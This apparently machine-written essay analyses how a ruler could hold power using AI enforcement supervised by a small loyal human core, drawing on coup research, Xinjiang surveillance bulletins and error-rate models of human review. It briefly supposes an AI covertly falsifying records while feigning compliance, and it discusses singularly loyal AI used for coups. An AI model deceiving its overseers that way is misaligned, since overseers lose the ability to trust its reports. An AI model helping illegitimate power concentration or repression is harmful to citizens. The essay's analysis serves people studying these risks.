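# A small loyal human core supervising AI enforcement: how much reliability the AI still needs

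## Why rulers need many people, and what a small core supervising AI would change

Every government depends on people to carry out its orders. If a ruler decides to close a newspaper or disperse a crowd, police officers, soldiers, judges and clerks have to do it, and any of them may refuse. Political theorists have long treated this dependence as a limit on tyranny. More recently, researchers who study AI risks have asked what happens to that limit if AI can do the work of the police, the army and the civil service.

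In hybrid enforcement, AI does most of the coercive and administrative work, and a small core of people the ruler trusts supervises it. The core reviews the AI's decisions, corrects the bad ones and authorizes the serious ones. This is less dramatic than the usual picture of full replacement, in which machines do everything and nobody remains who could refuse. A ruler with such a core would still depend on people, though on far fewer of them, and could tolerate an AI that makes mistakes.

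### How a ruler's staff can say no

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, argued that no government has ever rested on violence alone. She pointed to revolutions, some of which succeed even though states have always had far better weapons than their subjects. In her view, that advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. Once they stop, the weapons pass to the rebels, as happened within hours in the Hungarian Revolution. Even a totalitarian ruler, she wrote, needs a secret police and its informers. She saw the same dependence in the French crisis of 1968, when President de Gaulle had to visit his generals and make concessions to win their support because commands were not enough.

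Besides openly refusing an order, an official can withhold cooperation by losing a file, leaking a plan to the press, or defecting to the other side. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions officials who "slow-walk" their orders alongside soldiers who refuse them. The quieter forms probably matter more from day to day, since they are less risky for the official and a superior can rarely prove them.

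South Korea offers a recent case, though it is less clear than people tend to remember. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, as I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* recounts. According to the newspaper Newsday, enough lawmakers broke through the military and police blockade to vote the decree down unanimously. Martial law ended after six hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *South Korea's Democracy Remains Vulnerable* says only that the police and military "were not aggressive", which is milder than saying they refused orders. They did blockade parliament, and the Constitutional Court later removed the national police chief for carrying out the president's orders knowing they were unlawful. Plausibly, many of the people on the spot did roughly what the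 orders required and little more, which was still enough to let the lawmakers in.

Rulers' need for many people does check their power, but not reliably. Arendt observed that regimes with no power left can survive for a long time because nobody tests them.

### Seizing power takes few people, holding it takes many

The number of people a ruler needs depends heavily on the task. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a country, cites coups by 150, 60 and 10 soldiers. But governing a country afterwards takes a large staff.

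A group of soldiers too small to defeat the army may still be able to seize power. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to shoot their colleagues, and all of them want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. If a small group appears to have already won, it can get the army to go along even when most soldiers would prefer the old government, because they have no safe way to find out that they are the majority.

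That trick works only for a short time. Davidson's counterexample is a military coup in Ghana, after which discontent spread so widely that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. They had the guns, but the country could not function unless other people kept doing their jobs.

Depending on many people also shapes what rulers attempt. Davidson distinguishes the military coup from the "executive coup", in which an elected head of state dismantles the courts, the legislature and other checks piece by piece, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader needs many helpers for years, and a naked grab for power gives them no reason to help. The leader therefore has to find an ideology or justification that supporters can rally behind, and drop any plan that can't be justified to them.

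Holding power would require more reliable AI than seizing it. Davidson thinks a seizure could succeed if about 10 percent of a country's military AI were secretly loyal to the plotters, provided that the other 90 percent did nothing in the confusion. But nobody could run a tax office or a prison system with 90 percent of its AI doing nothing. Holding power means getting a huge number of ordinary decisions right every day, which makes the AI's reliability a serious constraint.

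### What loyal AI would change

Davidson and his co-authors argue that people who want to grab or entrench power need help from others, who have ethical standards, legal duties and loyalties of their own. Sufficiently capable AI could do the same jobs, and its developers could build it to follow one person's instructions, which they call singular loyalty. A ruler with enough AI of this kind can replace reluctant officials and soldiers who believe in the constitution instead of having to persuade them.

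The armed forces are the clearest case. In the interview with Filan, Davidson says that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, which makes it very hard for a president to enlist them in a coup. There would be no such expectation that robots able to fully replace soldiers would oppose breaking the law. Davidson thinks current law might even permit programming them to obey only the commander-in-chief, although he also thinks this would clearly go against the intent of the US Constitution. A president with such an army could ignore successive checks on presidential power and order drones to clear protesters from the streets.

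Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that anyone is plotting. They argue that, to the extent that states serve their citizens, they do so because they need the citizens' labour, taxes and military service. The security apparatus (police, intelligence services and the military) ties a government to its people in two ways. If the government badly mistreats its forces, or the part of the population that supplies them, the forces can overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. A single officer or a whole organization can also refuse an order. Automation weakens both ties. It also strengthens the apparatus through wider surveillance and autonomous military units, which makes protest somewhat less effective.

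Rulers have reasons to replace officials and soldiers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, "if successfully controlled", would not build their own power bases, take bribes or defy a superior out of conviction. War Room (2024), a US Army War College publication, adds two motives for totalitarian regimes in particular, a shrinking supply of recruits and the fear that soldiers may one day challenge the regime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible outcome in which a dictator's army and police are drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty and put down any uprising.

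As early as 1969, Arendt wrote that only "robot soldiers" could overturn the advantage that organized people have over weapons, by letting one man at a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased. A ruler would still need engineers to build, program and maintain the machines, as the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) points out in a comment on that passage.

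The argument's weak point is the condition "if successfully controlled". *Extreme power concentration* assumes that AI does what its operators want, and concedes that this is a lot to ask. Davidson replies that the ruler's belief about the AI's reliability matters more than its actual reliability. A president who knows that the AI is unreliable would be foolish to give it an army, but one who wrongly trusts it might go ahead, succeed, and later lose the country to the AI.

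That reply leaves out a third kind of ruler, one who has doubts about the AI but wants to use it anyway. Such a ruler would put someone they trust in charge of checking its work, as managers usually do with a capable but unproven subordinate.

### Three arrangements

With a human staff, people make and carry out the decisions. They may use computers, but the work stops if enough people stop working. With full automation, AI makes and carries out the decisions, and every mistake it makes takes effect because no human reviews its decisions first. In hybrid enforcement, AI does most of the work, and the core sees some of it before or after it takes effect.

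Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler now needs 50,000 people to police a province and could manage with 500 people and an AI. The 500 could still refuse orders, but the ruler can choose them individually, pay them lavishly and monitor each one, which nobody can do with 50,000. Most of the old check on the ruler would then be lost in the move from human staff to hybrid enforcement, well before AI replaced everyone.

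That step may also come early. If AI improves gradually, there should be a period when it makes too many errors to work alone but is good enough to work under human correction. Anyone guarding against illegitimate power who watches only for AI that could run a police force unaided would be watching for the wrong warning sign, or at least a late one.

There is some evidence that AI need not be excellent to support coercion. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices across different kinds of regime, from design to deployment. It finds that their recurring features, which include overreliance on automation, mass data pooling and gaps in oversight, are not necessarily tied to accurate or advanced systems. However, this does not show that a poor system can replace a staff. A flawed tool may well help a large police force repress people and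 still be useless to a small one, because the large force has enough officers to deal with the tool's mistakes.

Kulveit and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the middle arrangement. Writing about the economy, they expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for close human oversight. They also suspect that human review of an AI-run bureaucracy would come to rely on more AI. If that is right, a core of a few hundred people would have to either slow the AI to a human pace or approve work it had not understood. How stark that choice is depends on how many decisions need human review.

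### Reliability, as the ruler sees it

Reliability here means the share of the AI's decisions that come out as the ruler would want. If the AI releases a dissident whom the ruler meant to keep in prison, that counts as an error, even if the release was just. The error rate, written *e*, is the share of decisions that are wrong in this sense before anyone reviews them, so an AI with an error rate of 2 percent is 98 percent reliable.

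Reliability has two parts, competence, which is doing a task correctly, and obedience, which is doing it when ordered. A system can have one without the other, since it may obey every order but carry out many of them badly, or be highly capable but refuse an order.

At least one developer aims to build a highly capable AI that would refuse to help a ruler take power illegitimately. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, contains almost all of the argument that illegitimate rulers have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that advanced AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such power grabs require, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude must never help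 with the most flagrant attempts, and should use its judgement in less clear cases. This written intention doesn't guarantee how Claude will behave, and it doesn't bind other developers. Davidson notes that military drones have never checked whether an order was legal before following it. How obedient a ruler's AI is will depend a good deal on who built it and for what purpose.

Human review helps much more directly with competence than with obedience. If an AI deciding 10,000 applications to leave the country confuses two people with the same name and lets a wanted man go, a member of the core who opens the file in time can see that the birth dates differ and reverse the decision. If the ruler orders the AI to reject every journalist among the applicants and it refuses, the reviewer will easily notice but will have no decision to correct, because the work hasn't been done. The core must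 then either go through the 10,000 applications by hand or get someone to alter the AI. Covert disobedience falls somewhere in between. If the AI pretends to comply but lists the journalists as teachers, a careful reviewer might catch this in the same way as an honest mistake, though deliberate falsification is harder to detect.

How much hybrid enforcement would change depends on how far supervision lowers the reliability the AI must reach, and on how few supervisors are enough. If supervision barely lowers the required reliability, hybrid enforcement becomes feasible hardly any sooner than full automation. And if the work needs tens of thousands of supervisors, the ruler again depends on a staff large enough to refuse orders.

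## How the work is split between the AI, the core and people on the spot

Suppose a ruler has banned political meetings, and an AI that reads phone location data finds that a shopkeeper's phone spent an evening in a building where a banned meeting took place. The AI compiles a file on his messages, his relatives and the other phones in the room. It decides that the police should detain him and sends an order to the nearest station. Two officers drive to his flat, arrest him and hand him over to the guards at a detention centre. A month later his wife appeals, and either the AI or a person has to decide whether to release him.

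Members of the core can step in at several points. They can write the rule that makes presence at a meeting a reason for arrest, read the file before the order goes out or after the officers have reported back, and hear the appeal. The officers and guards can intervene too. The ruler picked them less carefully, but they sometimes know more than anyone in the core. If the shopkeeper bought the SIM card for his nephew, the file will look sound to a reviewer, but the officers may learn the truth soon after knocking on the door.

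So people on the spot supply information as well as force. AI could gather much of that information, for instance by phoning the shopkeeper or comparing street-camera footage with the phone's movements, but using force requires people or robots.

### Four places to put the reviewers

Approval before every action gives the core the most control. A reviewer reads the AI's proposal, such as to detain a shopkeeper, and signs or refuses it, perhaps with a second signature for the most serious orders. Since nothing happens without a signature, a reviewer who spots a mistake prevents it. But the reviewer sees only what the AI proposes. If the AI overlooks a man who organized a meeting, nobody receives a proposal about him, and the mistake goes unnoticed.

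Cases are delayed when the AI makes proposals faster than the core can review them. If the AI makes 1,000 proposals a day and the core can review 800, the backlog after 30 days is 6,000 cases, and a new one waits more than a week. Many of those proposals may be false alarms, because real opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches most of the ten but also flags thousands of innocent people (1 percent of a million is 10,000). Anastasopoulos and Lian write that if people have to verify every alert, alerts pile up and the speed and scale that made AI attractive begin to disappear.

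Human reviewers may be tempted to clear their queue by reading less about each case. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommended people in Gaza as targets. Formally, analysts approved every action in advance. According to the Israeli military, they checked that each target met the criteria of international law and its own directives. Investigative reports say that they spent only 20 seconds on each target, verifying whether the person was male, to meet performance standards.

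A core can save time by reviewing only exceptions. The AI handles ordinary cases alone and refers a case if it falls into a category the core has fixed, such as anything involving an army officer's family, or if the AI's confidence is low. Only referred arrests wait for review, and the reviewer sees a small and unrepresentative selection of the work. Nothing about the shopkeeper's file looks unusual, so he would go to prison and nobody in the core would hear of him until his wife appealed. Referral stops a mistake only if there is some warning sign, and the core has to undo the damage from any other mistake later, if it can.

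With checks after the fact, the AI acts on every case and the core reads some or all of the files later. This doesn't delay the action, and the reviewer knows more than one who signs beforehand, because by then the file includes the officers' report about the nephew. The core can also check a sample of the people the AI left alone, and might find the organizer the AI missed. Some mistakes are easier to correct than others. The core can easily unfreeze a bank account. Releasing the shopkeeper is also easy, but it only partly corrects the mistake, because it doesn't give back the month in a cell or calm the neighbours. Nobody can reverse a shooting, and an organizer who has fled abroad in the meantime is probably out of reach.

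The core can also give general orders in advance, without reviewing individual cases. For example, it writes "detain everyone whose phone was at a banned meeting", and the AI applies the order to the whole population. The AI can act immediately because the core's work is done when it drafts the order. The core sees only the text of its own order and perhaps some monthly totals. A badly drafted clause produces the same mistake in every case it covers. The core can revoke the order in a minute, but finding and releasing everyone it put in prison could take months. Such orders also go out of date. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people who know what the authorities look for switch to coded language or leave their phones at home.

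A ruler would presumably mix these designs according to how bad and how permanent a mistake would be. The core might sign every order to shoot, decide the arrests that the AI refers to it, spot-check fines and leave border stops to a standing order. How much each design lowers the final error rate depends on how many of the AI's mistakes reach a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer notices.

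### Machine flags and human arrests in Xinjiang

The Chinese authorities have paired machine flags with human decisions on a very large scale in Xinjiang, a north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Their main tool, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, collects data on residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* examines the phone app that officials use to access the platform. The organization obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it.

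The platform draws on cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and data that officials collect on home visits. It flags people who use a phone registered to someone else, use more electricity than normal or leave their registered area without police permission. The central system then sends an officer an "investigative mission". The officer questions the person or their relatives, may check their phone, and records whether they use any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. The officer then notes on a feedback form whether the person seems suspicious enough to need further investigation. Under work instructions that the University of British Columbia (UBC) published in translation, names go from the platform through the state security organizations to police stations and home-visit offices, then to the small local units where the person lives and works.

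Accounts differ on how sophisticated the system is. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor, described it to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) as artificial intelligence that replaces human judgement. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seems to apply simple rules, such as flagging a driver for investigation if someone else is the car's registered owner. This evidence is more direct because it comes from source code, but the code is from the app, and how the central system works remains largely unknown. *From Democracies to Autocracies* also concludes that simple rules, not machine-learned predictions, determined who was detained.

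ICIJ obtained four internal bulletins about the platform from June 2017, along with a manual for the detention camps. The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabrications. Several experts judged them authentic, Mulvenon among them, because they match the format of other classified Chinese documents. The bulletin with the most useful numbers is the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), which covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang. Between June 19 and 25, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" there. The bulletin lists what officials did about them:

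| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| "Education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| No outcome listed | 419 | 1.7% |

The last row is the difference between the total and the listed outcomes. Other figures don't quite match either. The numbers of flagged people in the four prefectures add up to 24,612, which is 200 too many, and the local surveillance figures add up to 2,148. These errors may come from the original or the translation, and they are too small to affect the overall pattern.

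None of the listed outcomes records that a person was found harmless. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that the authorities thought almost everyone flagged should be detained or interned, and selected the rest for closer surveillance. Even if officials cleared all 419 people in the last row, they would have rejected the machine's flags in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Some of the people they could not detain may also have been harmless, but the bulletin doesn't record this.

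The officials' orders help to explain this. Four days later, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) dealt with users of Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app. The platform had screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users and picked out 40,557 for investigation "one by one". Local officials had three days to report, which works out at more than 13,500 people a day. They were to send anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion to "concentrated training". A reviewer with those instructions has little reason to stop a detention, because any remaining doubt counts against the person.

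The local checks did turn up bad data. The first of these bulletins lists people who had moved away, phones not registered under a real name, mismatched identity papers, and dead people whose documents others were still using. The shopkeeper's SIM card was a similar problem. Officials also found civil servants and university students "difficult to handle", and the Command treated them separately. Civil servants whom the checks cleared were to settle the matter with their employer and write a guarantee, while students were to receive criticism and guidance.

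Whether this is a high error rate depends on what the rulers wanted. By the standards of a fair court, nearly every one of these detentions was wrong. Human Rights Watch thinks the aim was to detain as many "untrustworthy" people as possible, and for that purpose a false alarm does the rulers little harm. From the Command's point of view, the 5,508 people out of reach were the more serious failure. It ordered local officials to search for them, in some cases both where they came from and where they had gone, rather than writing them off as mistakes.

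That took a lot of people. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 cadres from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit and watch residents, roughly one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, in addition to the police. Human Rights Watch quotes an official whose colleagues had worked until their eyes were red to keep up with the work the platform generated. *The Karakax List*, a study of a leaked list of detainees, calls the region's system of control labour-intensive. Automating detection had created work for the people who followed up, since each flag meant a visit, a form and quite possibly an arrest.

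The platform is old technology, and present-day AI could read the files, follow up on mismatched documents and question people by phone. As early as 2019, Human Rights Watch expected that the authorities might collect some of the data more automatically. That would probably reduce the number of home visitors considerably, but it would do much less to replace the police officers who took 16,389 people into custody that week.

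### Office work

Sifting information is the easiest part to hand to AI. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) point out in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI agents can go through messages, bank records, location data and drone footage far faster than people can, and falling costs put this within reach of poorer states. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber describes police officers in Chinese cities who increasingly sit in command centres and watch screens, much like drone pilots. China's new law on ethnic unity forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" that unity, and Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce such broad rules.

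Two governments have talked about going much further. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that autonomous AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister told a forum in Moscow that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials.

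The Emirati statement is a plan with a deadline, but it counts operations rather than staff. If renewing a licence is an operation, a government could automate half its operations and keep most of its staff. The Russian minister was talking about people, but only about what AI could do. Neither statement shows that a ministry has run for a year with half its officials gone. The Emirates would also depend on foreigners, since OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's flagship AI data centre. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the end of the month.

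Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that a bureaucracy can exist without people. Their *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that large AI models are like markets and bureaucracies, which organize relations among people, and that it is a mistake to see the models as future agents with their own motives. A language model's answer draws on the writing of a great many people, even though the person asking seems to be dealing only with a machine. On this view, AI in a ministry changes who deals with whom but does not remove the people. Farrell and Shalizi expect messy results, because imperfect technology will interact with imperfect institutions.

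This is a fairly persuasive argument against a government with no people in it. It is weaker against hybrid enforcement, which keeps some people by design and could still remove most of the old check on the ruler.

A regime will also find it hard to limit the number of people it depends on to run the machines. Gunitsky, drawing on an article he wrote with Bruce Schneier, points out that a regime can't tell in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to hold on to many more than it will use. Although a few engineers may be enough to run the system, the ruler has to keep the whole profession reasonably content. When IT specialists began to leave Russia after February 2022, the government offered them subsidized mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their companies from taxes.

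### Arrests, drones and prisons

An AI that has read every message in the country still cannot arrest anyone. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing": AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Rulers would then still be constrained, as they were before AI, by their need for people willing to make arrests.

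Iran is the clearest recent example. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the cameras were failing to stop women from defying the code in public even before January 2026. That month, millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979, which reached all 31 provinces. The cameras couldn't clear the streets, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

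The events in Iran show that a state with widespread automated surveillance still needed large numbers of armed men when people stopped obeying, and that it brought in some of them from abroad. They can't show how a force of capable robots would have performed, because Iran had cameras but no such force.

Armed machines could change this, but those in service in late 2026 still need people to operate them. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) is by a former US company commander who was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says the "AI-enabled" drones now in use are mostly flown by pilots and run narrow AI built for particular tasks. Someone has to switch on a small drone before it flies, and crews load the larger attack drones onto catapults. He also doubts that armies will change quickly. The US military has more than two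 million troops, and it used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

Steckler argues against the idea that a rogue AI could overpower governments. A ruler has an easier task in one important respect, because a ruler can order crews to launch the drones, while a rogue AI would have to seize the drones or trick people into launching them. The ruler still needs the crews, and replacing an army's equipment still takes time. But equipping one loyal unit could be much faster than re-equipping the whole US military.

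Ground robots are further behind. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, reported in 2025 that police in Massachusetts, Los Angeles, Houston and several other places had used robot dogs, some of which can open doors. New York had tried a 400-pound patrol robot with a 360-degree camera and 16 microphones. These machines mostly collect video and sound. Lawfare judged semi-autonomous police robots to be at an early stage but expected their use to grow substantially as they become cheaper and better. Arrests are harder than patrols, and a drone can kill someone more easily than it can bring them in for questioning. Officers making an arrest have to get into a flat, restrain someone who may resist, and take them away alive.

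Rulers can also avoid some arrests. During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave each person a coloured health code that determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. A few officials could confine many people this way without sending anyone to their doors. Freezing bank accounts might work similarly. But such measures work only if most people comply and someone, or a locked gate, stops those who don't. When protests broke out in several cities that November, the surveillance system struggled to contain them, and the government soon dropped most of its pandemic controls.

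By rough arithmetic, the physical work takes thousands of people. Suppose each of the 16,389 detentions in that one week in southern Xinjiang occupied two officers for four hours. That is about 131,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for nearly 3,300 officers. If one guard can watch 20 people, the 15,683 people sent to the camps would need 784 guards on duty at a time, and about 3,300 on the payroll to cover nights and weekends. These staffing ratios are invented, and remote-controlled doors might halve the number of guards. But the camp manual that ICIJ published required guard posts and patrols in addition to cameras and alarms, and staff had to accompany any detainee who left the camp. It also set a minimum stay of one year, so those guards would still be busy when the next week's detainees arrived.

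A ruler can make these people less likely to refuse. The Xinjiang app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks and logs their location when they submit information, which makes it harder to skip a visit or lose a file. But officials sometimes manage to push back against such monitoring. According to Gunitsky, a Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust flagged 8,700 officials, and local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. A ruler can also hire people with no ties to the population, as Iran did with its foreign militias. Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars in 2011 for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts.

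Monitoring officers and guards or recruiting them from abroad may make them more obedient, but the ruler still needs them. Even if 500 loyal reviewers could handle all of a province's paperwork, the province would still need thousands of people to make arrests and guard prisoners, at least until robots can do that work. The headcount should include these people, however small the core is.

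## How much review lowers the reliability the AI needs

A human core too small to make the arrests can still correct the AI's mistakes, which lowers the reliability the AI needs. How much lower depends on two numbers. The referred share of errors, *s*, is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that reach a human reviewer, whether the AI passed them on or the reviewer picked them for a check. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer notices and corrects.

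Take 100 wrong decisions, with *s* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8. Ninety of them reach a reviewer, who corrects 72. The other 28 stand, ten because nobody looked at them and 18 because the reviewer missed the mistake. Review therefore removes a share *s·h* of the errors. If the AI's error rate is *e*, the share of all decisions still wrong after review is

*residual error = e(1 − s·h)*

If the ruler tolerates a residual error of at most *T*, the AI may err at a rate of up to

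*permitted error rate = T/(1 − s·h)*

Without review the permitted rate would be *T*, so review multiplies it by 1/(1 − *s·h*). This factor, the review gain, is about 3.6 with the numbers above. If a ruler can tolerate 28 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, the AI would have to be 99.72 percent reliable working alone, but only 99 percent reliable if this core reviewed its work.

| Arrangement | s | h | s·h | Review gain |
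|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random check of 5% of decisions | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 1.05 |
| AI refers half its errors | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| AI refers most of its errors | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| Same AI, perfect reviewers | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 10 |
| AI refers nearly all its errors | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 17 |
| Reviewers see every decision | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 |

A random check of 5 percent of decisions finds at most 5 percent of the errors, so it barely lowers the reliability the AI needs. A tenfold gain requires 1 − *s·h* to be 0.1 or less, so *s·h* has to be at least 0.9. Since neither number can exceed 1, both have to be at least 0.9, and if one is exactly 0.9, the other has to be 1. If the AI hides a fifth of its mistakes from reviewers, the gain is at most fivefold, however good the reviewers are.

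The gain is also very sensitive to small changes in *s* and *h* when both are close to 1. If a ruler believes that *s* is 0.99 and *h* is 0.95, but each is really 0.05 lower, the gain is 6.5 instead of 17.

Industrial safety has a similar ceiling. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that a plant operator responding to an alarm will typically fail one time in ten, even in a well-designed system, and one time in 100 at best. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a basic alarm and the operator's response with cutting risk by a factor of up to ten. Claims of a larger reduction have to meet a stricter standard. For the most important alarms, operators should also have a simple written procedure that never varies. Someone judging a political file is unlikely to have one.

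Suppose, for illustration, that AI error rates halve every year. A gain of 3.6 would then make hybrid enforcement feasible a little less than two years before full automation, and a gain of 10 would make it feasible a little more than three years before. With random 5 percent checks, the lead would be less than a month.

Review makes this difference only for an AI whose error rate lies between *T* and the permitted rate. A better AI doesn't need the core, and a worse one makes too many mistakes even with it. When *T* is very high, as it seems to have been for false alarms in Xinjiang, the ruler may not need review.

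### A million decisions a day

Suppose an AI makes one million decisions a day about fines, permits, searches and arrests. Its error rate is 1 percent, *s* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.8, as before, and half the cases it refers are real errors.

| | Per day |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions the AI refers | 9,000 |
| Correct decisions the AI refers | 9,000 |
| Total referrals | 18,000 |
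| Mistakes reviewers correct | 7,200 |
| Mistakes reviewers miss | 1,800 |
| Mistakes the AI never refers | 1,000 |
| Mistakes remaining | 2,800 |

The core reviews 1.8 percent of the decisions and removes 72 percent of the mistakes. If it had picked 18,000 cases at random, it would have found 180 mistakes and corrected 144. The AI's sorting therefore lets the reviewers correct fifty times as many mistakes with the same number of reviews. The share of referrals that are real errors doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines the workload. If only one referral in ten were a real error, the core would have to review 90,000 cases a day to make the same 7,200 corrections.

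So far the reviewers have only missed mistakes. They can also overturn decisions that were correct. Let *q* be the share of correct decisions that reach a reviewer, and *f* the share of those that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

*residual error = e(1 − s·h) + (1 − e)·q·f*

Factories have long had the same problem with inspectors who pass bad parts and reject good ones. In 1975 Case, Bennett and Schmidt worked out formulas for the quality of the parts leaving a factory under nine inspection policies when inspectors make both kinds of mistake.

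If reviewers in the million-decision example wrongly overturn 5 percent of the correct decisions they see, they add 450 mistakes, leaving 3,250 instead of 2,800. The AI's own error rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.84 percent to bring the total back to 2,800.

A reviewer who rejects almost everything will catch nearly every mistake but still do a poor job. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that check recommendations, illustrates its measures with rates of 99 percent for catching wrong recommendations and 58 percent for rejecting correct ones. At those rates, the reviewers of the 18,000 referrals would miss only 90 mistakes but create 5,220 new ones. In all, 6,310 mistakes would remain, more than twice as many as with the less vigilant reviewers.

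Reviewing everything can also be worse than reviewing nothing, because reviewers wrongly reverse some correct decisions. Suppose the AI is right 99 percent of the time and the core could read all one million decisions. If the core caught 80 percent of the mistakes and wrongly overturned just 1 percent of the correct decisions, it would correct 8,000 mistakes and make 9,900 new ones. Reviewers need a good reason to overrule an AI this accurate, and in a full review they won't have one in most cases.

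### When a machine should decline to decide

The computer scientist C. K. Chow published the standard rule for when to refer a case in 1970. Let a wrong decision carry a loss of 1 and a referral a smaller loss, λ. If the AI's decision has a probability *p* of being right, acting on it carries an average loss of 1 − *p*. The AI should therefore refer the case whenever this is greater than λ, which means whenever *p* is below 1 − λ.

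*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with a penalty of 0.2 for referring a case. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80 percent, answers no if it is below 20 percent, and refers everything in between. It doesn't matter whether the probability is 88 or 96 percent, because the answer is yes either way.

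*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that can either carry out a decision or pass it to a human. If a mistake causes four times as much loss as a review, the model should act only when it is at least 75 percent likely to be right. The paper also proves that a steady bias in the model's estimates increases the loss. A model that overestimates its chances by ten percentage points will act when its true chance of being right is only 65 percent.

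Under Chow's rule, the AI refers its most doubtful cases first, so each further referral removes less error than the one before. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that rejecting cases becomes less effective as the desired error rate falls. The mistakes the AI still misses are in cases that look safe. In the million-decision example, raising *s* from 0.9 to 0.99 means finding another 900 mistakes. If these are spread across cases where the AI is right 98 percent of the time, it would have to refer 45,000 more cases to find them. Referrals would rise three and a half times, while the review gain would rise only from 3.6 to 4.8.

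*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to doubt an AI's prediction, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the available facts don't settle it, or when the model is too simple to capture the true pattern. More training data often doesn't help. If the file shows only that the shopkeeper's phone was at the meeting, more files like it won't show who was carrying the phone. A case is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data, as when dissidents invent a new code. People may also create novel cases deliberately to mislead the model. A system that detects only one of these problems will let through mistakes caused by the other.

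Selective prediction builds on Chow's idea. Each case gets a score, and the AI acts only on cases that score above a cut-off. Researchers plot the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps against the share of cases it keeps. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. An ideal AI with a 1 percent error rate could refer 10,000 of its million decisions to humans and be right about the rest.

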